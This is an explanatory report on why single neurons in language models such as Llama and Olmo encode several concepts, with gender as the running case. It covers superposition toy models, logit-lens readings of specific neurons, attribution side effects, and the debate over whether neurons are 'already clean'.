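# Polysemantic gender neurons: why single neurons encode several concepts, and how attribution methods handle them

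## What a gender neuron is, and what it means for a neuron to have several meanings

A gender neuron is a single unit in a neural network that some method has identified as carrying information about gender. Most recent work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. These models learn associations from their training text. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, give an example from Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. After "The nurse is a", the model ranks "woman" 15th and "man" 109th as the next token; after "The guard is a", it ranks "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. Much of the interest in gender neurons comes from the hope that a handful of neurons produce this difference, so that an engineer could find them and reduce their activity.

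A neuron found in this way often has other functions too. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to, or acts on, several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic when it has only one. The label "gender neuron" describes how someone found the neuron and doesn't rule out other functions.

### How a neuron adds to the output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector, which acts as a running representation of the text so far, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this representation into probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. The neurons in this report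 are mostly the hidden units of the feed-forward part.

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k(x)\, v_k$$

Here $x$ is the running representation that enters the layer, $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$, a single number, and $v_k$ is that neuron's output vector. Training fixes the output vector, and only the activation changes with the input, so a neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector.

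In the older design the activation is $a_k(x) = \sigma(w_k \cdot x)$. The dot product measures how well the input matches a pattern $w_k$, and the function $\sigma$ flattens the result when the match is negative. The most common choice of $\sigma$, called ReLU, sets every negative value to zero, so that the neuron is either off or positive. Llama and Olmo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, use a gated design with two input patterns per neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it as follows (leaving out the index $k$):

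$$a(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish stays close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28. The second factor has no lower limit. Suppose the gate pattern matches with strength 3 and the other pattern with strength −2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts the output vector instead of adding it. If the gate match is −1 instead, both factors are negative, and their product is a small positive activation of about 0.5.

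Strongly negative activations are thus ordinary in these models, and each neuron has two poles, one for each sign. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which pole ends up positive after training is arbitrary.

Yu and Ananiadou found a neuron in layer 20 of Llama-7B whose output vector favours "herself", "mother" and "woman" over "himself", "son" and "male". Its activation was 1.09 for the nurse sentence and −0.03 for the guard sentence. A neuron in layer 14 has the opposite orientation, with "himself" at its positive end, and its activation was −0.06 for the nurse and 0.18 for the guard. The signs of these activations mean that both neurons promote female words in the nurse sentence and male words in the guard sentence. But the layer-20 neuron promotes female words strongly and male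 words barely at all, so it seems to detect one gender more than it switches between two, though two sentences are weak evidence for either reading.

Even the small dip of Swish below zero matters. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports an experiment that zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small set of neurons. The models then did much worse on grammar tests, but zeroing the negative inputs of many more neurons outside the set had little effect. So an analyst who looks only at large positive activations can miss part of what a neuron does.

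### Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

The last step of a transformer multiplies the running representation by a vocabulary matrix $U$, which has one row for each token, to give every token a score. Applying $U$ directly to a neuron's output vector $v_k$, a shortcut known as the logit lens, gives a list of scores $Uv_k$, one per token. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. When the activation is negative, it does the reverse.

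In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) used an attribution method to find the neurons in Olmo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to the models' answers on a collection of prompts, also called GKnow, that call for a gendered next word. They then applied the logit lens to these neurons. The table gives six of the ten neurons they list. The label L31N8077 means neuron 8077 of layer 31.

| Model | Neuron | Top tokens | Bottom tokens |
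|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B | L31N8077 | spokesman, ils, handsome, ico, Brothers | she, her, herself, woman |
| Olmo-7B | L30N10936 | Rob, Tim, Mark, Core | Laura, Sarah, Rachel, Anna |
| Olmo-7B | L30N5440 | him, them, her | he, she, s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L23N13431 | bey, Desc, Crom, Kop | Mark, Gene, Rob, Phil |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L24N12384 | Ell, Eld, zier, Ker | John, Jones, Smith |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L30N13342 | him, ihn, ihm | he, He |

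L31N8077 comes closest to what one would expect of a gender neuron. A negative activation raises "she", "her" and "woman". A positive activation lowers them and raises "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers", along with two fragments, "ils" and "ico". The fragments may also be masculine. "Ils" is the French masculine "they", "-ico" is a masculine adjective ending in Spanish and Italian, and other foreign masculine pronouns, such as the German "ihn" and "ihm", appear in the Llama neurons. But "ils" also ends "pencils" and "ico" ends "Mexico", so the fragments could instead be a second, unrelated meaning. We can't tell which from the list of tokens alone. The fragments may also be noise, since *Circuit Insights* (2025) warns that the tokens a unit promotes or suppresses often include random ones unrelated to its function.

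L23N13431 is harder to interpret. One end has men's first names, and the other has "bey", "Desc", "Crom" and "Kop", which have no obvious connection with women or with one another. Perhaps the neuron has a second meaning there, or perhaps that end is rarely used. Gerstner and Schütze observed that many neurons reach much larger activations on one side than on the other, and that the larger side is often easier to interpret. It is also uncertain whether the end with men's names encodes gender. In the neighbouring layer, L24N12384 has "John" together with "Jones" and "Smith", which looks more like a group of common English names, including surnames, than a group of men. Both neurons also came from prompts where the expected answer is a name, and Llama gave that name an average probability of 0.16 per cent or less. Veloso and Schütze themselves regard the neurons from such prompts as less reliable.

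They use a loose test for an "interpretable" neuron, which requires only one gender-related term among its ten top or ten bottom tokens. Of the ten neurons they list, only three separate feminine words from masculine ones, and all three are in Olmo. Several others sort pronouns by grammatical case. For example, L30N5440 has "him" and "her" at one end and "he" and "she" at the other, so it mostly tracks the pronoun's case and has little to do with gender.

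The lens is also limited because it treats the output vector as if it went straight to the vocabulary matrix, when later layers may still transform it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails on the intermediate states of some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its outputs are hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because the representation drifts from layer to layer. This is a minor worry for L31N8077, which is in Olmo's last layer, but a larger one for L23N13431, which has eight layers after it.

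### What "encodes gender" can mean

Saying that a neuron encodes gender can mean that gender in the input makes it fire, that it pushes the output towards a particular gender, or that the model fails at some gender-related task without it. A neuron may meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) addresses the first question by comparing two models' activations on masculine, feminine and gender-neutral sentences. It scores each neuron on how much its activations for one category differ from those for the other two, combining a standardised difference in means, a difference in the odds of a positive activation and a relative difference in means. On the larger of the paper's datasets, the neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cluster in the first one to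 three layers. The five Llama neurons that Veloso and Schütze list, from the base version of the same model, are in layers 23 to 30. Some of this gap comes from the logit lens, which works best late in a model, but much of it is what we would expect if early neurons detect gendered words and late neurons help to produce them.

The formula doesn't require a neuron's output vector to resemble its input patterns. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in Olmo-7B that fires when the model is leaning towards words like "today" or "nowadays" and then promotes "these", presumably because "these days" would fit. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found that only a quarter of neurons have an output vector clearly aligned with either of their input patterns, although they caution that geometric similarity is an imperfect guide to similarity of meaning. Work on learned features also separates inputs from outputs.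 *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests how well a description of a unit identifies its triggers and, separately, how well it captures the unit's effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature separate input and output scores.

Only an intervention can answer the third question, because a network can extract a characteristic of the input that has no influence on the final output, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A neuron can also affect gendered predictions without encoding gender. Two neurons in layer 2 of Llama-7B ranked among the ten most important for gendered predictions over 1,000 sentences, yet they fire on the marker that opens every text, before any gendered word, and their output vectors are unreadable through the logit lens. When Yu and Ananiadou set both neurons to zero,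 accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 51.9 to 7.5 per cent. Gendered predictions may well depend on these neurons, as does nearly everything else the model does.

### Which gender?

Factual gender is part of a word's meaning. A sister is female, so "she" is the correct pronoun. Stereotypical gender is a guess based on a social association, as when a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she". Linguists also call these lexical and social gender. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. It can differ from the person's sex, as in the German noun "Mädchen" (girl), which is neuter. English has no grammatical gender, so findings about gender neurons in English may not carry over to languages that have it.

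Models treat factual and stereotypical gender differently, and the difference is larger for feminine terms than for masculine ones. In Veloso and Schütze's prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave "she" an average probability of 55 per cent after factually feminine nouns such as "sister" and 15 per cent after stereotypically feminine terms. For "he" after the corresponding masculine terms, the figures were 66 and 55 per cent. "He" seems to be partly a default that the model uses when the context contains no strong evidence against it. First names are a borderline case. GKnow counts "Mary" as factually feminine, though Veloso and Schütze concede that such an assumption can be wrong.

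Most studies also treat gender as binary. You et al. added their neutral category for this reason. Veloso and Schütze used only two genders, partly because their models rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns, and acknowledge that this choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary people.

### Unrelated meanings and related ones

The standard example of polysemanticity is an image-recognition neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, as described by the introductory site AISafety.info. In experiments, researchers found that only cats and cars activated the neuron. If it responded to a shared property such as sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should have activated it too. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

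Even a single pole can encode several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, hold that most neurons are polysemantic, and they split a neuron's weight vector into parts. Their method rotates the vector until its scores concentrate on a few tokens, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks those tokens and repeats the process, 50 times in all. To check the parts, they had a language model write sentences that did and did not match a part's description, then tested whether the matching ones activated the neuron more. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the parts scored 0.58 and 0.71 on this test, compared with 0.20 and 0.25 for a random baseline. A list of five top tokens may therefore show only the strongest of several meanings.

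Entanglement means that related signals share units, and in this field the term mostly refers to factual and stereotypical gender. For example, the attribution method picked neuron L31N8077 both for prompts with words like "sister" and for prompts with words like "nurse". The cat-and-car test would not reveal anything odd here, because both kinds of prompt call for a feminine pronoun. Whether the neuron is also polysemantic depends on what drives it towards "ils" and "ico". To find out, an analyst would have to collect the texts that activate that pole.

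The boundary between polysemantic and entangled neurons is not always sharp, because whether two concepts are related is a matter of judgement. Case and gender, for example, are distinct properties, but every English "him" carries both. The distinction still matters when removing a bias. Deleting a polysemantic neuron may damage an ability unrelated to gender, which a broad enough set of tests has a good chance of detecting. If the neuron is entangled, deleting it may weaken the link between "sister" and "she" as well as the link between "nurse" and "she", and a test that measures only stereotypes will show an improvement.

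## Theory: why a network would put several concepts in one neuron

The theory of superposition explains how a layer can store more features than it has neurons. In this theory, each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons, and a stronger feature moves the activations further along its direction. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores a 101st feature, some directions must overlap and some neurons must represent more than one feature. The idea is old, but in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave what they believed was the first unambiguous demonstration, using networks small enough to inspect weight by weight.

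### The toy model

The network receives a list of numbers $x$, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of hidden neurons, $h$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The transpose $W^{\top}$ reads each feature back by measuring how far $h$ points along that feature's direction, and the constant $b$ can subtract a little noise. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

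$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In a language model, the importance of a feature would correspond to how much it improves the prediction of the next word.

Storing a feature lowers the loss, but overlap between features raises it, because an active feature makes those it overlaps with look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are neurons never lowers the loss, so the network keeps the most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes negative interference harmless whenever only one feature is active.

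A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, works through the smallest case, in which two features share one neuron and each is present with probability $p$. One feature sets the neuron to +1 and the other sets it to −1. The network recovers them by applying one ReLU to the neuron's value and another to its negative. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network misses both, so the expected error is $2p^2$. A network that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would have an expected error of $p$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. When each feature appears in 1 per cent of inputs, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller, because the two features rarely appear together.

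As features become rarer, the best way to assign them to neurons changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one neuron, varying how often the features appeared and the second feature's relative importance. Depending on these settings, the second feature was not represented, shared the neuron with the first, or had the neuron to itself. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross, so they compare the switch to a phase change such as freezing. With five features and two neurons, the network represented only the two most important features when all were common. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. If language models behave similarly, a modest change in the training text could determine whether a concept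 shares its neurons.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose two neurons must store three features: female gender, legal text and arithmetic. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart. Let gender be (1, 0), legal text (−0.5, 0.87) and arithmetic (−0.5, −0.87), and let $b = 0$.

When only gender is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). The dot products of this vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the output recovers gender exactly. The same holds for each of the other two features alone. When gender and legal text are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the output recovers each feature at half strength.

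| Features present | Neurons 1 and 2 | Output (gender, legal, arithmetic) | Output with neuron 1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Legal text | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Arithmetic | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| Gender and legal text | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The encoding fails completely in the last row because the three directions cancel, giving the neurons the same activations as an empty input. But if each feature appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, only about one in a hundred texts with any of these features has more than one.

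Suppose an analyst wants to remove gender and looks for the neuron responsible. A simple attribution score multiplies a neuron's activation by its weight on the output. On prompts that contain only gender, neuron 1 scores 1 and neuron 2 scores 0, so the analyst attributes gender entirely to neuron 1. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes gender, but legal text and arithmetic also fall to 0.75. The scores didn't reveal this side effect because the prompts contained neither concept. On legal prompts, neuron 1 would have scored (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is exactly the amount lost.

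Looking at the neuron's strongest positive activations wouldn't have helped either, because only gender pushes neuron 1 up, while the other two features push it down. The choice of test texts also matters. On legal texts about women, deleting the neuron raises the recovery of legal text from 0.5 to 0.75 because it removes the interfering gender signal. Someone who tested only on these texts would conclude that the deletion had improved the network.

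### When features line up with neurons

Gender lies along neuron 1 in this example only because we drew it that way. Rotating all three directions by the same angle leaves every output unchanged, since the output depends only on the angles between them, but it changes the effect of deleting a neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, gender is at (0.71, 0.71), and setting neuron 1 to zero halves gender, leaves arithmetic at 0.93 and cuts legal text to 0.07.

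Elhage and colleagues say that a layer like this has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing makes the axes of individual neurons special. The residual stream of a transformer is one example. A feed-forward layer does have a privileged basis because it applies an activation function to each neuron separately. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

To test how strong this effect is, they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a model with ten features and five hidden neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When features were present 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important still had their own neurons, but three others shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 per cent, all five neurons were polysemantic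 and together represented eight features. Below about 4 per cent, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

A dedicated gender neuron is therefore compatible with the theory, even in a network where other neurons are mixed. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment, which is that the task did not need the hidden ReLU and the network used it as little as possible. They then trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require the ReLU, and found that a single neuron could help compute several of them.

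### Which features get a dimension of their own

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the sharing as a budget. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In general, the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

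At the lowest possible loss, a little extra capacity must be worth the same to every feature that shares. Otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one to another. A feature for which extra capacity is still worth more than this common rate when it already has a full dimension keeps that dimension to itself. A feature for which even the first bit of capacity is worth less gets nothing. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network that squares its activations. There, a feature with importance $v_i$ shares a dimension when

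$$\frac{2}{k-1}\,\lambda < v_i < \lambda$$

The threshold $\lambda$ depends on the number of dimensions and competing features. The kurtosis, $k$, measures how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. When $k$ is 3 or less, no importance satisfies the condition, and every feature gets a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, $k$ is 1 divided by the probability that the feature is present. If it is present a quarter of the time, it shares a dimension only if its importance is between 0.67 and 1 times the threshold. If it is present 1 per cent of the time, the range widens to between 0.02 and 1 times the threshold.

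Gender seems a good candidate for a dimension of its own, because English text signals it constantly and a model needs it to choose pronouns. That dimension may not line up with a single neuron, however. Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change their capacities, so a feature with a capacity of 1 could still be spread over many neurons.

### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

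The capacity account and the original toy model both assume that a network has fewer dimensions than features. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough dimensions. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues point out that this isn't superposition, because the features' directions don't overlap. Someone who knows only how the neurons respond can't tell this case from one with too few dimensions. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes many researchers and grantmakers for treating the two ideas as the same.

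Chance can also put several concepts in one neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) note that a network's weights are random before training, so each feature happens to be linked slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the rest. If training penalises activity spread over many neurons, that small difference grows until one neuron carries the feature alone. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest link to two unrelated features and ends up carrying both. They call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to noise in the neurons as well as to such penalties.

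With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, the chance that a given pair of features starts closest to the same neuron is $1/m$. About half of these collisions last, because in about half the two features push the neuron in opposite directions. The expected number of accidentally shared neurons is therefore roughly $n^2/4m$. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments on a toy network roughly matched the formula. Widening the layer reduces accidental sharing but doesn't eliminate it at any realistic width.

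A neuron formed in this way would have a different concept at each pole. This could explain a neuron such as L23N13431, which has men's names at one pole and unrelated fragments at the other, though there is no evidence yet that it does. The result also depends on the toy network having only one feature present at a time, so that sharing a neuron did no harm. That assumption fits gender poorly. Unrelated concepts rarely appear together in real text, but gender appears alongside almost every subject, so training would have many chances to separate it from an unrelated concept that happened to share its neuron.

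### Gender as a correlated feature

The features so far have been independent, but in training text gender is correlated with occupations, first names and family roles. Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when pairs of features always appear together. Their networks put the two features at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. When features were too common for superposition to work well, the networks merged each pair, $a$ and $b$, into a single feature along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which loses the difference between them. If a language model merged "female by definition" with "associated with women" in this way, someone editing the model couldn't delete the stereotype separately.

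In the toy model, features that never appear together tended to take opposite directions. Masculine and feminine pronouns rarely suit the same position in a sentence, so we would expect them to be at opposite ends of a shared direction. Neuron L31N8077 fits this pattern, with "she" and "her" at one end and "spokesman" at the other.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial features with real words. They took 10,000 common words from Wikipedia text, recorded which appeared in each passage, and trained the toy network to compress these records. Related words clustered together, and their overlap often helped the network reconstruct them. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better in real passages, because the surnames of the band's members counted as evidence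 for the word. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". Similarly, "nurse" and "she" could support each other in a language model, and removing the link would then remove evidence that usually improves prediction.

These experiments don't show that correlation alone can cause mixing. In a smaller test with twelve correlated features, the network gave each feature its own direction, at right angles to the others, once it had twelve dimensions. Correlation determined which features shared directions, but they shared only when there were too few dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, complicates this. The clusters of related words faded when Prieto and colleagues went from 200 to 800 dimensions, then returned when they added weight decay, because the clustered arrangement needs smaller weights. However, even 800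 dimensions are far too few for 10,000 words, so the network was still short of dimensions.

For gender, there is a simpler reason to expect mixing in a network of any size. Both "sister" and "nurse" make "she" more likely as the next word. A language model has to represent the reason separately only to the extent that the two words are used differently, as when a text uses "he" for a nurse. It might therefore learn one feature, roughly "a feminine word is likely next", where a person would see two. Veloso and Schütze found that the circuits for factual and stereotypical gender, meaning the parts of a model sufficient for each task, overlap heavily. This overlap is consistent with either a single feature or two features that share components.

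The other concepts a gender neuron encodes are weak evidence of why it is mixed. Superposition of independent features works best for concepts that rarely appear together, such as gender and an obscure technical topic, while correlation groups concepts that often appear together, such as women and nursing. But a network can be short of neurons and trained on correlated text at the same time. Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. Elhage and colleagues note that correlations influence which features end up together, so two models trained on similar text may form the same mixture, and finding it in both wouldn't prove that it is a single concept.

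A feature's frequency may also affect mixing, apart from its correlation with other features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. It attributes mixing in their units to how often features appear together, and two very common features can often appear together without being correlated. The analysis doesn't cover neurons, but if the result carried over to them, gender could mix with many other features because it is so common.

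Some neurons may appear to mix concepts because the same spelling can have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared word forms distort measures of superposition. "Mark", "Gene" and "Rob", three of the names at one end of L23N13431, are also ordinary English words. A neuron that detected only the spelling "Gene" would look polysemantic because it would respond in both biographies and biology headings.

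### From toy models to language models

Researchers choose the features of a toy model, but nobody has a list of the features in Llama or Olmo, so nobody can compare the number of features with the number of neurons. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and admit that this is slightly circular. The theory also treats each feature as a single direction, whereas Shi and colleagues cite language-model concepts that span several dimensions or lie along curves.

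The numbers in the two-neuron example don't transfer to large layers either. With the same readout, deleting one neuron would remove only a ten-thousandth of the strength of a feature spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, but nearly all the strength of a feature concentrated in that neuron. Features can also overlap much less in a large layer. With three features in two dimensions, at least one pair of directions must overlap by 0.5 or more (on a scale where identical directions score 1). With 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, that minimum falls to about 0.01. Toy models show that both concentrated and spread-out arrangements are possible, but we can't learn from them which one a language model uses for gender.

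Shi and colleagues describe work on real language models in which prediction error falls with model width roughly as superposition predicts. That work treats each token as a feature and examines the final step, where the model scores the vocabulary. It doesn't measure the layers in between, which contain the gender neurons. Shortage, rotation and accident could all contribute to polysemantic neurons in those layers, and according to the survey, nobody has measured how much each one does.

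## Observation: what individual neurons respond to

Toy models can't show which concepts share a neuron in Llama or Olmo. The most direct way to find out is to run a large collection of text through the model, record one neuron's activation on every token, and read the passages where the activation is highest. A person or another language model then briefly describes what those passages have in common. Almost any twenty passages have something in common, so we need to test the description on passages its author hasn't seen.

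*Sparse Transformer* (2026) contains a simple version of this test. The language model GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, based on the examples that activated them most strongly. For each neuron, it then used only the description to sort 20 new examples, ten of which activated the neuron. For an ordinary transformer, the sorting was right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, so the descriptions were of little use. For a transformer designed to keep only its strongest activations, it was right 87 per cent of the time. The researchers also examined 20 of that model's neurons by hand and found that each responded to one recognisable concept, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

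In simulation, a language model reads a description of a neuron and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a new text. The score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations. A vague description such as "words about people" may be enough to sort examples into active and silent, but the model can rarely use it to predict which word activates the neuron most.

### What the strongest examples leave out

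Suppose a neuron responds to "she", nursing and ballet. In every 1,000 tokens, its activation is 3 on ten occurrences of "she", 2 on ten words about nursing, 1 on ten words about ballet, and 0 everywhere else. In a million tokens of text, the 10,000 strongest examples are then all "she". Nobody reads that many, so someone who looks only at the strongest examples would miss the neuron's responses to nursing and ballet.

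The resulting description, "the pronoun she", would also score well in testing. *Sparse Transformer* samples ten active examples in proportion to their strength, so on average five would be "she" and the other five would be about nursing or ballet. The description would correctly classify the first five and the ten silent examples, scoring 75 per cent while missing two of the neuron's three concepts. In a simulation, it could account for 64 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activations.

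The remedy is to read examples from the whole range of activations. The early study *Curve Detectors* did this for neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The weaker activations came from edges and angles, which resemble curves, and the researchers concluded that any second function would have to be rare. In gated models such as Llama, the range has to include both positive and negative activations.

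A single description may also be the wrong format for a neuron. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that neurons with several distinct concepts are widespread in language models, and that methods which describe a neuron in one pass struggle to capture them. Their method uses several cooperating language-model agents instead. However, a system that looks for several meanings can split one broad concept into pieces.

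### Cats and cars, BERT and GPT-2 XL

Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret such examples since at least 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*. This study of InceptionV1 made the model's cat-and-car neuron the standard example of polysemanticity. The accepted interpretation, which AISafety.info repeats, was that the neuron had simply acquired two unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. This circuit became an early example of superposition.

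Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the examples that most strongly activated a neuron in Google's language model BERT could suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The strongest examples are only the closest matches in the dataset, and what the neuron responds to may be broader or may not appear there at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this dependence on the dataset among the reasons why researchers moved away from neurons.

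The illusion is a particular risk for gender neurons. Tests of gender bias often use template sentences in which little changes except an occupation and a pronoun. A neuron that responds to short words, subjects of verbs or hospitals could look like a gender neuron on these sentences, because they contain few other patterns that could activate it.

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and reported the results in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly, then tested the description by simulating the neuron on further text. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

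The test scored how well a description explained a neuron's responses, so this figure doesn't measure how few neurons have a single meaning, although many people took it that way. If the imaginary neuron above responded equally strongly to all three of its concepts, the description "she" would explain only 33 per cent of the variance and fail. The description "she, nursing or ballet" would pass easily, even though the neuron was just as mixed. A neuron with one subtle meaning would also fail if GPT-4 described it badly.

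### The claim that neurons are "already clean"

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 XL project, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that rejects the usual interpretation of both. He argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning, and that researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

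Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion and that it planned to spend part of the new money on its core product. The company would benefit if customers believed that neural networks were easy to understand, which is a reason to want outside checks, though Cammarata is also arguing against his own earlier work.

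He now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train.

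These extra examples support the new reading, because the old one gave no reason to expect a pool table. They also show a gap in the earlier argument, which ruled out sleekness as the common property but not every other candidate. Still, a common shape may not explain everything the neuron does. *Zoom In* also listed cat legs, which fit the V shape less obviously, and HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars. A useful test would compare the neuron's response to a plain V with its response to a cat's face with a rounded outline. If the rounded face still activated the neuron, the neuron would be responding to something about cats besides their shape.

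### How a neuron could grow several meanings

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron starts with one concept during training, then begins responding to related concepts, and can spread from those to others. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last meanings unrelated. Under superposition, the meanings don't need to be connected.

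In his view, much of the apparent mixing comes from poor tools or from readers who give up too early. The newsletter thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that fired on "pr", on apparently random strings from web addresses, and on some Bengali text. The strings were in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. When he decoded them and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

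Cammarata also studied how neurons in image models develop. He retrained the original InceptionV1, followed its least legible neurons, and saw them spread into neighbouring concepts. He also trained versions with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved one. He then varied the size by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for different cars. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, we would expect to see this most clearly in the smallest versions.

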